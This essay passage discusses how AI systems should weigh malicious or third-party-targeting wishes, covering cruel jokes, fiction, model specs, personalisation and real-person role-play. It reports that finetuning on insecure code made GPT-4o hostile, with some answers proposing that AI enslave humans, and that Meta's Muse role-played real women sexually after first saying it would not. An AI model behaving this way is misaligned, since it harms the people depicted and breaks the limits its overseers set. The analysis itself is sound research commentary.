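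The rule gives the bully's wish no weight and still counts his sister's worry, which Dworkin's filter would remove. It also allows a rude verse from Daniel's friends if he would enjoy it, and it allows the feuding neighbours their verses if each accepts the other's in return for his own. A reader suggested a weaker protection, under which people could have all knowledge of themselves deleted from others' minds. Cederborg replied that fanatics who think heretics must be punished on principle can hold that view without knowing of any particular heretic.

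The rule has to say whether "concern" for Daniel means wanting what he wants or wanting what someone else thinks is good for him. Only the first reading protects a heretic from a zealot who sincerely believes that punishment will save the heretic's soul. Milder versions of the zealot's concern are common, and Mori cites an experiment in which people preferred giving others a health treatment to giving them cash.

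The most important objection for AI is that the rule lets wrongdoers veto other people's wishes about them. A fraudster would not approve of counting his victims' wish to see him caught, and that wish hardly comes from concern for him. The victims could say they want their money back, which is a wish about themselves, but almost any wish can be reworded this way. The bully could say he wants a good laugh. An assistant would also have to guess what Daniel would approve of, usually from the account of someone who dislikes him.

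### What the model learns from malice

A developer who is unpersuaded by these arguments may still want to keep malicious wishes out of training because of what they could do to the model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or hostile to people, some proposing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave essentially no such answers.

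Two of the control experiments are more relevant to Daniel than the main result. In one, the users' messages said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The code in the answers was the same, but the hostility did not appear. The model seems to have learned from the examples' implied purpose as well as their content, so an apparent motive can matter in training even though it does not change the harm. In the other, the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It then complied with far more of them but showed much less general hostility.

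The second control is closer to the pupil's case, because he asked for cruelty and got it. Training on such exchanges would probably make a model more willing to help bullies, but there is less reason to expect it to make the model malicious in general. OpenAI researchers later reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect in a model like Betley's. The risk is a reason to check what malicious data does to a model, but it does not show that every such example is dangerous.

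The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, has a more distant worry, that a spiteful AI would be more willing to fight. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. This covers a general wish to harm, vengefulness, and spite towards particular groups. A spiteful AI would be pleased by its opponent's losses, so a conflict that destroyed resources on both sides would seem less bad to it.

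They describe several ways in which training could produce spite. An agent could learn it because a reputation for spite can frighten others into giving way. If training rewards whichever agent finishes ahead of the rest, hurting the others directly helps an agent earn reward. A model could also infer spite from human feedback, copy it from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, or develop it through some other failure to generalise properly. Their proposals include filtering human data, telling the people who give demonstrations what to avoid, and scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank.

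The argument is conceptual, without experiments, and Macé and colleagues are not confident that early training can shape the final goals of an AI whose alignment has failed. They also suggest which human wishes a model is most likely to copy: they consider a general wish to impose large costs on others rare in people, and a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing ubiquitous. This need not contradict the one-third figure in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, which concerned payoffs to another person in an experiment. If Macé and colleagues are right, a developer who looked only for sadists would miss the most common source of spite in the data, people who feel wronged.

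### Satire, complaints and punishment

Most of these arguments depend on the motive behind a wish, which developers usually can't see and which is often mixed. A user might ask for a comic sketch in which a health minister gets lost in a hospital he closed, both to make a political point and to enjoy the minister's embarrassment. A rule that rejected any request containing malice would reject a great deal of satire. Discounting only the malicious part of the wish would allow the sketch, because the political part remains, but somebody would have to estimate how large each part was. If the test is instead whether the sketch wrongs the minister, it passes, because people in office have to put up with ridicule of what they do there. A sketch about his daughter's stammer, requested with the same motives, would fail.

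Excluding malice can hurt victims who complain. Suppose a woman wants help with a complaint to her employer about a manager who groped her. Being safe at work is worth 5 units to her, and his disgrace would give her another 3. If the employer dismissed him, he would lose 6. The complaint has a net value of 2 if her wish for his disgrace gets full weight, but −1 if it gets none (k = 0), which would mean the assistant should refuse to help her. The numbers are invented, and counting her colleagues' safety would probably make the total positive again. But the calculation is still wrong, because it treats the manager's loss as equal to an innocent person's. A crude test of effect makes the same mistake, because the complaint is meant to have consequences for him.

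Where the woman sends her complaint is a better guide to whether an assistant should help than how she feels about the manager. Under a complaints procedure, her employer should hear his side before anything happens to him, whereas a post to 10,000 followers would give him no such hearing. An assistant that helps with the complaint does not need to know whether she hates him or be certain that she is telling the truth. A liar could make the same request, but the employer is in a better position to find out.

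The sources disagree about whether wanting to punish wrongdoers is spiteful. Suppose the brother of a murdered man wants help with a statement asking the court for a long sentence, and he wants the killer to suffer whether or not it deters anyone. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* treats punishing people who break social norms as prosocial, and distinct from spite, envy and malice. Macé and colleagues count an intrinsic wish to harm wrongdoers as spite, and exempt only punishment that serves some further purpose. They cite a review suggesting that people do not consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, so many ordinary wishes for punishment would be spiteful by their definition. The brother's wish also fits the definition of a malicious preference, because the killer's suffering would satisfy him in itself.

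The assistant can help the brother anyway, since the judge decides the sentence and the killer has a lawyer. If the brother asked for the home address of the killer's mother, the assistant should refuse, even if he said he wanted to send flowers.

### Judging by motive or by effect

The table shows how both tests apply to these cases. Here, the motive test rejects any request or judgement with detectable malice, and the effect test rejects any that would probably cause a third party wrongful harm.

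| Case | Motive test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel verse, from a bully who hides his motive | Accepts | Rejects |
| Cruel verse, from a pupil who means no harm | Accepts | Rejects |
| Hospital sketch, from a user who admits to hating the minister | Rejects | Accepts |
| Complaint to the employer, from a woman who admits to wanting revenge | Rejects | Accepts |
| Address of the killer's mother, "for flowers" | Accepts | Rejects |
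| Rater's habit of marking down Daniel's dialect | Accepts | Rejects |

The motive test gets all six cases wrong. They were chosen to show its weaknesses, and it would do better with a bully who admitted what he wanted. But a truthful victim is more likely to mention her anger than a calculating bully is to mention his pleasure. Even perfect knowledge of motives would not help with the pupil who means no harm, or with the dialect. The effect test has difficulties too, because somebody has to decide which harms are wrongful, and whether the address request would lead to harm is a matter of probability.

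Motive remains useful as evidence of what will happen next. If a user says he wants the address to frighten the killer's mother, his statement is direct evidence of the risk. Motive also matters in training, if Betley's first control is a reliable guide, because the purpose an example implies can affect what a model learns from it. Neither use requires a developer to measure how much of a person's satisfaction is malicious.

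Wishes can also be given zero weight under an effect test, which excludes all approval of a reply that wrongs a third party, whatever the reasons for that approval. This protects Daniel better than excluding only malice does. In the earlier example of the humiliating clip, the viewers' innocent amusement could outweigh his loss even if malice counted for nothing. Under an effect test, none of their pleasure in the clip counts, so it can't justify the clip however many viewers there are.

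## Is wanting cruelty in fiction or jokes a wish that someone suffers?

A novelist who asks an assistant for a torture scene wants only a depiction of cruelty, and nobody suffers when the assistant writes it. Most people who enjoy crime novels would be horrified to learn that the author had committed the murders. The bully, however, wants Daniel to actually be humiliated, and the verse is his way of bringing that about.

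One way to tell a taste for fictional cruelty from a wish that someone suffers is to ask how the person would react to learning whether the victim was real. A reader who learned that the victim in a torture scene was a real person would probably enjoy it less, or feel ashamed of having enjoyed it. A bully who learned that the target of a cruel verse did not exist would lose interest in it. A reader who enjoyed the torture scene more on learning that it was true might have a malicious preference, but not certainly, because people read about real murders out of curiosity or fear and would still rather the victims were alive.

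The thriller reader's pleasure doesn't depend on anyone's suffering, so a developer who sets k to zero has no reason to make fiction gentler.

A fictional frame may also affect what a model learns. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code was harmless when the code was presented as material for a security class. The same may be true of a villain's speech in a novel, though they did not test stories.

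### Four questions

Four questions help to sort requests for cruel stories and jokes:

1. Is there a real, identifiable target?
2. Will the output reach the target, or people who know them?
3. Does it invite anyone to do something to the target?
4. Does the user enjoy the story, or the person's pain?

If a story or joke involves no real person, other questions about the user's wish hardly matter. If it does, an assistant can get some evidence about what the user enjoys by offering to replace that person with an invented one. Many users who want a story will accept. A user who insists on the real person wants more than the story alone, but may have an innocent reason. For example, a sketch about a minister who closed a hospital loses its point if the minister is imaginary.

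| Request | Real target? | Reaches them? | Invites action? | Story or pain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture scene in a novel | No | No | No | Story |
| Joke about a disaster | Victims and their families | Depends on where the user posts it | Rarely | Usually the joke |
| Roast of oneself | Only the user | Yes, by choice | No | The joke |
| Roast of a colleague | Yes | Yes, often with an audience | Sometimes, if others join in | Either |
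| Sexual role-play as a real woman | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, if the user may meet her | Usually neither, but desire |
| Story that demeans an ethnic group | The group | Yes, if the user publishes it | Sometimes | Often contempt |

A torture scene in a novel is the easiest case when the victim is invented. If the novelist gives the victim a neighbour's name, job and street, the scene could frighten that neighbour. Otherwise the main risk is practical detail that someone could use to cause harm. Readers need to believe that a poisoner knows her trade, but that doesn't require the correct dose.

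Whether a joke about a disaster hurts anyone depends largely on when and where it is told. Hardly anyone alive would be hurt by a joke about the *Titanic*, but a joke about last week's bus crash could hurt a grieving mother if the user means to post it under her tribute to her son. The target also matters. A joke about the company that skipped the brake inspections is sympathetic to the passengers, so an assistant can often write it without knowing where it will be posted.

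An assistant can be ruder when a user asks for a roast of himself than when the target is someone else, because he will see the result and can stop whenever he likes. But the assistant usually can't check that the user is describing himself. A pupil could pretend to be his classmate Daniel, who has a funny accent, ask for a roast, and read it out in class. If a request lists many of a named person's features but gives no sign of how he feels about them, the assistant has some reason to suspect this, though it will miss many such cases.

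When a user wants jokes for a colleague's roast, whether they hurt him depends mostly on the subject. If he once sent his holiday photographs to the whole company by mistake, he has probably told the story himself, but jokes about his divorce or his stammer are more likely to hurt him. His laughter at the roast is poor evidence that he agreed to it, because he is sitting next to his manager. The assistant can ask in one line whether he knows about the roast. The user can lie, but a user who hasn't considered the question may then think about it.

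The case of the ethnic group is harder because no single person is the target. A novel about a lynching needs racists who talk like racists, so the presence of contempt in the text isn't enough to judge it by. It matters more whether the story as a whole gives readers reason to think the contempt is deserved. Fiction can also encourage readers to act. *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 novel by the American neo-Nazi William Pierce, describes a truck bomb attack on the FBI's headquarters, and Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995, had promoted the book. One private story is unlikely to have any such effect, but an assistant that writes such stories for anyone who asks can add a great many of them to what people read about the group.

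The four questions don't capture every reason to refuse. The philosopher Morgan Luck pointed out in *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2009) that most people accept games in which players murder characters but not games in which they sexually abuse children, although neither has a real victim. Developers forbid sexual content about children in fiction too, partly because they fear it could feed demand and make real abuse harder to detect. Luck's puzzle is whether these possible effects explain the whole difference in people's reactions, or whether some pleasures are bad even when they harm nobody. Anyone who believes the second has to accept that a preference for a depiction can be objectionable in itself, and then has to explain why a preference for depictions of murder isn't.

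### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Rules from OpenAI's system messages, from developers who build on its models, and from users follow in that order. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The *Model Spec* also bars erotica and extreme gore but makes exceptions for creative and other suitable contexts, so a novelist can get a gory scene.

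According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user's request to be roasted generally outranks the policy against abuse, because that policy has lower authority. This works well when the user is the only person who might be hurt, but third parties have no authority in the chain of command. Daniel can't override anything, so his protection depends on OpenAI having written rules that the pupil can't override. The 2025 version of the Model Spec raises this conflict with the case of a user who wants help harming another person, and treats it as one that specific rules have to resolve.

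OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups the rules around five values, one of which is care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences. Both give the model a reason to think about Daniel before it writes a joke about him.

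The practical change may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command basically unchanged, with guidelines still weak defaults. OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity, which it described as style guidance, though Mowshowitz thinks they were more than that. The root rules now put more emphasis on private personal information, which could help people whose details appear in someone else's story.

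Another new root rule affects fiction when the model can act as well as write. The model must "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task appears to be a simulation. Suppose an assistant with access to a user's email plays a blackmailer in a game the user has set up. It can write the blackmailer's letter into the story, but if it sends the letter to a real address, the recipient gets a real threat, even though the letter was written for a game.

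Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its assistant Claude should think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic lists refusing to engage with fiction among the failures of an overcautious assistant. It counts creative work among the values Claude should weigh against possible harm, but recognises that a user can hide a harmful request inside a story. A company that builds a product on Claude can't make it demean users in ways they would not want, which leaves room for a roast that the user has requested.

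Neither document shows how models behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully reflect the updated guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, points to significant gaps, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's rules prohibited.

### Complaints from comedians

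Caution also harms people, as comedians have described. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues held workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Most did not find the language models of 2023 very useful as writing partners. One compared the models' jokes to slightly less racist cruise ship comedy from the 1950s.

Several comedians called the models' safeguards a form of censorship. In one case a model declined to write a comic monologue from the point of view of an Asian woman, but wrote one for a white man. The rule was presumably meant to protect Asian women from mockery, but it also blocked comedy written from their point of view. It failed because it was based on who the joke was about, not whom it mocked. A comedian who wants to joke about her own family is in nearly the same position as someone who asks for a roast of herself.

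Twenty comedians are a small sample, and all had chosen to work with AI. The models are also long out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how often current assistants refuse such requests. The complaint about offence still matters, though, because comedy often works by saying what a cautious person wouldn't. Raters who mark down everything that might offend someone will teach a reward model to prefer inoffensive jokes even when they aren't funny.

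### Do depictions make people crueller?

If fictional cruelty made people cruel, a developer could have a reason to restrict it even when it targets no real person. Psychologists have studied this question most thoroughly with violent video games, and they disagree mainly about how small the effect is.

*Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior in Eastern and Western Countries* (Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues, 2010) combined studies with about 130,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (Ferguson, 2015) combined 101 studies of children and adolescents and estimated the correlation at about 0.06.

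A correlation can arise because aggressive people choose violent games, so studies that follow the same people over time are more useful. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 young people. Playing violent games predicted later physical aggression, with a standardised effect of about 0.11 after controlling for participants' initial aggression, and about 0.08 after adding all the other available controls. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 samples and found an effect of 0.06, which was close to zero in the better studies.

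If aggression and time spent playing violent games both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of people who play more than the median would also be more aggressive than the median. With a correlation of 0.06, the share would be about 52%, and with no relationship it would be 50%.

The main disagreements are about method. Laboratory studies often measure aggression by the length or volume of a noise that participants send to an opponent, and critics doubt that this predicts violence outside the laboratory. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Even the highest estimates from this research are a weak reason to refuse a novelist a torture scene. Video game players also take part in the violence, often for hundreds of hours, and readers of a novel do not.

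The evidence is different for jokes about real groups. In *More Than "Just a Joke"* (Ford, Boxer and colleagues, 2008), men read sexist jokes, sexist statements that were not funny, or neutral jokes, and then said how much they would give to a women's organisation. After the sexist jokes, men who were more hostile to women were willing to give less. The statements and the neutral jokes had no such effect. In a second experiment, men watched comedy sketches and then divided budget cuts among student organisations. After sexist sketches, the more hostile men cut more from the women's organisation, apparently because they thought the people around them would approve.

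On this account, jokes make people who already feel contempt more comfortable acting on it, but don't create the contempt. The experiments were small and the participants were students, so they are not strong evidence of what happens in ordinary life. But the mechanism is relevant to whether a joke invites action, because a listener can conclude from a joke that nobody in the room will object, even if the joke doesn't urge him to do anything.

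Language models can also introduce stereotypes that the user didn't ask for. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) had ChatGPT generate pictures and then make them "funnier". Across 600 images from 150 prompts, the funnier versions showed more old people, people with high body weight and people with impaired sight, and fewer women and people from racial minorities.

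The user wanted a laugh and nobody had wished harm on old or fat people, but the system made them the target of the joke. The pattern also suggests that developers had guarded against mockery based on race and sex and had paid less attention to other groups, though we can't tell from the study what happened in training. Developers who respond only to the complaints they hear will protect the groups that complain most effectively. If they also considered who each joke is about, they would protect the other groups equally well.

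### When the character is a real woman

The clearest recent case of a depiction that targets real people involves Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Adult users can have sexually explicit conversations with it. In November, the technology site 404 Media published tests in which Muse played real women. Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026) describes the tests in detail.

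The first tester was Vanniall, an adult performer in New York. Fans had told her that they "practised" talking to her with chatbots, so she posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention. Muse agreed to play her. When she told it never to say no, it refused. Its stated reason was that it would not turn a real person into someone who consents to anything.

Vanniall then suggested a character "inspired" by her, called Vee. Muse replied that it could invent a character with general features, but could not rename Vanniall and keep her identity. According to 404 Media, it then did so anyway. It generated pictures that closely resembled her and included a pendant she had worn for years because it held her cat's ashes. Within a few messages, the conversation went from ordinary to insistent flirting. Muse then escalated to a sexual scene set at her convention stand, where in real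 life she had once had an uncomfortable experience with a fan.

Afterwards Vanniall told Muse that this amounted to playing her, and it agreed that the combination of face, hair, clothes, necklace and setting did. The reporter, Samantha Cole, repeated the test with a new account that held almost no information about her. After a few prompts, Muse role-played explicitly as Cole, this time without any objection about real people. It also made a picture of her from a photograph on her publisher's website, but refused to make a more explicit one. When she asked whether the real Cole would agree to her image being used this way, it answered "probably not".

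Muse had correctly identified the problem at least twice, once before the role-play with Vee and once after the role-play as Cole. But its rule seems to have covered only the name, and the character kept everything else that made the woman identifiable. A better test is whether someone who knows her would recognise her. Cederborg proposes that a wish about someone should count only if it shows concern for that person or that person would approve of it, which gives the same answer here. Muse's "probably not" suggests that a model can sometimes apply this proposal, though it would have to do so before it starts the role-play.

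Meta did not respond to the specific tests. It referred 404 Media to its general position that Muse is for adults, conversations are private, and it does not block legal adult behaviour. A spokesperson had earlier quoted Muse's internal instructions that adult sexual expression is legal and that Muse should respect the intensity the user chooses. In October, according to Clubic's *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*, Meta also distinguished a private exchange with a personal assistant from promoting sexual services on a social network. Adult performers had complained that Instagram restricted them for much less.

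A user's privacy and adulthood are good reasons to leave them alone with an invented character, but Vanniall was not a party to the conversation. Her objection would be the same if every user were a consenting adult who never showed anyone the transcript.

A private fantasy about a celebrity wrongs nobody, but Muse added pictures, which users can copy, and details from old photographs that the fan might not have known or remembered. It also set the scene somewhere he could go. Vanniall worries that someone could use Muse to find her, because her public schedule is known. In *Taken*, an InnovationAus article about earlier Meta chatbots, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the head of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, describes a similar risk from obsessive fans who talk to a chatbot with a performer's face and words.

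Nobody has measured how often such role-play leads to contact with the real person, and for some users it may replace contact. Research on violent games can't settle the question, because the characters in those games are invented and players can't meet them. The tests show that a few prompts were enough, but the two testers set out to find the limits, so the tests don't show how often ordinary users get the same result.

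The fan's wish is probably not malicious. Lust, loneliness or nervousness would explain it, and setting k to zero would leave it at full weight. He also loses less from a refusal than it seems. Suppose role-play about the real woman is worth 10 units to him, and role-play about an invented performer at an invented convention is worth 8. Muse could have given him the 8 without involving Vanniall, so he loses 2 if it refuses to play her. If nothing but Vanniall herself will do, he loses all 10, but then she is plainly the target of his wish and her own wishes matter more.

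Meta had already faced this problem in 2025, when Reuters found chatbots on its platforms that posed as Taylor Swift and other stars without their permission. A Meta employee had made at least three of them. Reporter.gr's *Η Meta έφτιαξε chatbots με την Τέιλορ Σουίφτ και άλλες διασημότητες*, a Greek account of the investigation, reports that the bots often insisted they were the real stars, made sexual advances and invited users to meet. Meta's rules banned direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parody, and some of the bots had no such label.

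A label can keep users from being deceived, but that is only part of the problem. A flirting copy of a singer makes no comment on the singer, as a parody would. California's law on the commercial use of a person's name or likeness has an exception for entirely new works, but Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the bots qualified because they simply used the stars' images.

In July 2026 Meta withdrew a feature of its picture generator, Muse Image, about a week after its launch. *Győztek a felhasználók* (Infostart, 2026) reports that the feature let users make realistic pictures of any stranger with a public Instagram account. Meta said the feature had missed the mark. It had also said its safeguards prevented sexual pictures of real people, and in the November tests Muse refused to produce nudity. But it still used public photographs to make suggestive pictures of a woman,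 with no indication that she had consented.

OpenAI drew the line in a similar place when it considered allowing adult content. Joanna Jang, who helped write the Model Spec, said that sexuality and nudity matter in some creative work, but ruled out deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. The Grok pictures fall on the wrong side of that line too. Most people would not call them fiction, but even if xAI had described each one as an imaginary scene, the women in them would have been no better off.

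### Cruelty to the chatbot

Some users are cruel to the chatbot itself, and insult it for hours or make it beg. Whether a chatbot can be a target depends on whether it can suffer, and nobody knows that. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as an easy precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Its usage policy of October 2026 also covers repeated abuse of Claude. A user who is sure the chatbot feels nothing wants a depiction of suffering, while one who hopes it really suffers has a malicious preference, even if it feels nothing. Because the policy covers repeated conduct, Anthropic doesn't have to tell these users apart. But the policy could also catch a playwright who spends an evening rehearsing an abusive husband's lines with Claude as the wife, so whoever applies it has to look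 at what the playwright and Claude are writing.

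## How far may a personalised assistant follow tastes that target other people?

An assistant that remembered its earlier conversations with the playwright would know that the abusive lines belonged to a play. Remembering users is part of personalised alignment, which fits a model's behaviour to one person's preferences instead of the combined preferences of many people. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. She thinks a personalised model can serve people with unusual preferences better without serving anyone else worse.

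Daniel could gain from this, because some reward models score replies lower when they are in a dialect like his family's. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, think personalised models may adapt better to dialects. But Gârbacea's argument is that other users lose nothing, which doesn't cover the people a preference targets, and a pupil who enjoys humiliating Daniel is also a user with an unusual preference.

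### A pool of one

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe the aim of current training as an average over users:

π_s(y|c) = E_u[π_p(y|u, c)]

Here π_p is the probability of reply y in context c that suits user u, and π_s is the shared model's target probability for that reply. Suppose one pupil in 100 wants the cruel verse 90% of the time and the others want it 1% of the time. A shared model that matched the average of about 1.9% would rarely write the verse for anyone, including the bully. Strong training would make the verse even rarer.

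A model fitted to the bully alone would write the verse 90% of the time. If the developer trained it at β = 10, starting from a model equally likely to write the verse or a tease, the 9-to-1 odds of getting the verse would become more than three billion to one. In the shared model, the same kind of training nearly erases his taste.

Discounting his malice wouldn't help much, because he would still favour the verse out of ordinary amusement, and the raters who felt sorry for Daniel are no longer in the data.

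A stored user profile can also preserve a grudge for months. Gârbacea warns of value lock-in, in which a system satisfies people's current preferences so well that they never meet the friction that would make them reconsider. A man might stop talking about his ex-wife when his friends get bored, but he can go on indefinitely with an assistant, which receives only his side.

### Profiles, rewards and prompts

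Some systems store a profile of the user's tastes. In the version Guan and colleagues describe, each taste is a number from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (strong liking). The system rates a reply on the same qualities, multiplies each rating by the matching taste, and adds up the results. Suppose the pupil's taste for humour is 0.5. The cruel verse rates 0.6 for humour and 0.9 for mocking Daniel, and the tease rates 0.8 and 0. With no stored taste for mocking Daniel, the tease scores 0.40 and the verse 0.30. The verse scores higher once that taste passes 0.11. If each joke he approves adds 0.02 to it, six jokes are enough, although he never asked for a crueller assistant. Guan and colleagues say most existing methods assume tastes stay the same in every context, so a taste learned from banter could also affect an email to Daniel's parents.

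Developers can also fit a reward model to each user. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, infer a list of 32 numbers from each user's comparisons and use it to shift the reward model's choice between two replies. The comparisons stay on the user's device. Because one person provides little data, the method draws on users with similar preferences and learns to ignore the rest. A bully's reward model could therefore learn from other bullies and ignore the people who would object.

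In Koo and colleagues' test, half of the simulated users had only Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and the other half only its harmlessness comparisons. With ten users and a small model, Gemma-2B, a judge preferred the personalised model's replies to those of an unadapted model 73% of the time for helpfulness and 96% for harmlessness, compared with 52% and 83% for a standard shared method. But the design treats harmlessness as a preference that only some users have. A user from the helpfulness half has no comparisons that count against hurting Daniel, and the main results do not show how that user's model would handle such a request. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce harmful biases.

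The cheapest way to personalise an assistant is to leave the model unchanged and add the user's instructions, or facts about him, to the prompt. Gârbacea thinks prompts can change a model's surface behaviour but can't easily change how it reasons. Developers also have to condense long histories into summaries, and the lost detail can matter to other people. For example, a note that a man says his ex-partner lied about money could be shortened to say that she is a liar, which would then affect every later conversation. For deeper changes, developers can train a small set of extra parameters for each user. Gârbacea cites a system that runs thousands of these sets on one graphics chip.

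### What stays fixed

Gârbacea does not want assistants to follow every taste. She sorts behaviour into three groups:

- **Free to personalise:** style, tone, length, format and level of expertise, which mainly affect the user.
- **Personalise with safeguards:** value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people and emotionally charged situations. Users should be able to see and correct what the system has learned about them.
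- **Fixed for everyone:** factual accuracy, safety-critical information, and content that harms third parties, whatever the user prefers.

Kirk and colleagues (2024) sort the limits on personalisation by who sets them. The law rules out content such as incitement to genocide. Companies then set limits on content that is lawful but harmful or disputed, and users are free to choose within what remains. Nobody can override a limit set at a higher level. An earlier version of the framework, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), makes the company that supplies the model responsible for the legal limits, including those on threats of physical violence or sexual assault. Kirk and colleagues also note in the 2024 paper that Mill's harm principle could permit personalisation that hurts nobody else.

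The two schemes can lead to different results for Daniel. A verse about his accent is probably lawful in most places, so Kirk and colleagues would let each company decide whether to allow it, whereas Gârbacea would forbid it everywhere if it counts as harm to a third party. Her scheme protects him better, but somebody still has to decide how much humiliation counts as harm.

### An ex-partner, a joke and a neighbour

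It also matters where the output goes. The table shows one way to apply the limits to three tastes.

| Taste | Output stays in the chat | User reads it, then sends it | Assistant sends it unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt for an ex-partner | Allowed, with safeguards | Blunt but not degrading | Practical messages only |
| Ethnic jokes | On request, if the company allows them | Not to people they could hurt | Never |
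| Rudeness to a neighbour | Allowed | Curt but not abusive | Brief and civil |

A man who wants to complain about his ex-partner is in an emotionally charged situation, so Gârbacea's safeguards apply. They give him, but not her, the right to inspect and delete his profile, although much of it may be about her. The assistant could protect her by recording what he says about her as his claims, not as facts, and by leaving his contempt out of tasks that don't need it. An email about collecting the children, for example, doesn't need to reflect his view that she is vain. But if she had been violent towards him, an assistant with no record of it might suggest that they meet alone.

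Someone who enjoys ethnic jokes in private hurts nobody directly. Kirk and colleagues accept that a user may want a rebellious or "anti-woke" model, but think a racist or extremist one risks serious harm to other people. Personalisation can blur this line. If a user asks for ten ethnic jokes and his profile records this as a taste, the assistant may offer more unprompted, or write in the same tone when he wants help choosing between job applicants. To prevent this, a company that permits such jokes could provide them only on request and never store the taste. The company might still have a reason to refuse them. In the experiments on sexist humour, hostile men seemed to act on their hostility because they thought the people around them approved. An assistant that always joins in might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

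A standing order to answer a neighbour rudely is more than a choice of tone, because the rudeness falls on someone who didn't choose it. *Personalisation within bounds* accepts that a user may want a rude or sarcastic model, but in that case the rudeness falls on the user. People may be curt with their neighbours, and a company needn't ban a sharp letter that the user has read. With a standing order, though, he decides once and then stops checking what is sent. If the neighbour writes three times a week, she gets more than 150 rude replies a year, including one when she warns him that water is coming through his ceiling. Insults that are trivial one at a time can also add up to harassment.

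### Does competition protect anyone else?

A user whose assistant refuses a request can try another company's. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) see this choice as a strength. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, they prove that competing companies can serve every user well even if no company shares any user's aims.

In their model, each company commits to a way of conversing with each user. The user picks a company, talks to its assistant and then acts. Her payoff, u_i(a_i, y), depends on her action a_i and on the true state of the world y, about which the companies have information. A company may care what every user does, but its payoff must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user. F_ji is company j's part for user i. The main condition is that the companies' parts can be combined, with weights w_ji that are never negative, to give roughly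 the user's own payoff:

u_i(a_i, y) ≈ Σ_j w_ji × F_ji(a_i, y) + constant

Suppose one company gains when a doctor treats heart patients correctly and another gains when she treats cancer patients correctly. Neither has a stake in all her patients, but together their interests match hers. The theorem implies that in every equilibrium she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that has the information the companies share. An equilibrium is a situation in which no company can gain by changing its own assistant.

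If she did worse, either company could offer her the ideal assistant, and she would switch. The offer would change only her behaviour, so a company would make it if that raised its part for her. In equilibrium neither company wants to make the offer, so neither part would go up. But her payoff is a weighted sum of those parts, so it couldn't go up either, which contradicts the assumption that she does worse.

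This argument fails when a company must offer everyone the same assistant. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two companies and two users, in which each company would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other ignorant. As a result, neither company tells either user anything useful.

The model's only players are companies and users. Suppose a man wants to know where his ex-partner works so that he can confront her there, and his payoff is 1 if he goes to the right address. A company that gains whenever any of its users does meets the condition by itself. If it knows the address, the theorem guarantees that he does as well as if the company had told him. The guarantee holds even if nine other companies refuse, because only some companies have to meet the condition. If every company lost by the confrontation, the condition would fail and he would have no guarantee.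 In this case, the woman needs companies to withhold the address, which the paper counts as a failure.

Collina and colleagues also prove that, under personalisation, adding a user with any preferences leaves existing users' guarantees intact. But those guarantees would not protect a woman who already used the assistant from a man who signed up, found her and harassed her. The harassment would not appear as a loss to her in the model, because her payoff there doesn't depend on what he does.

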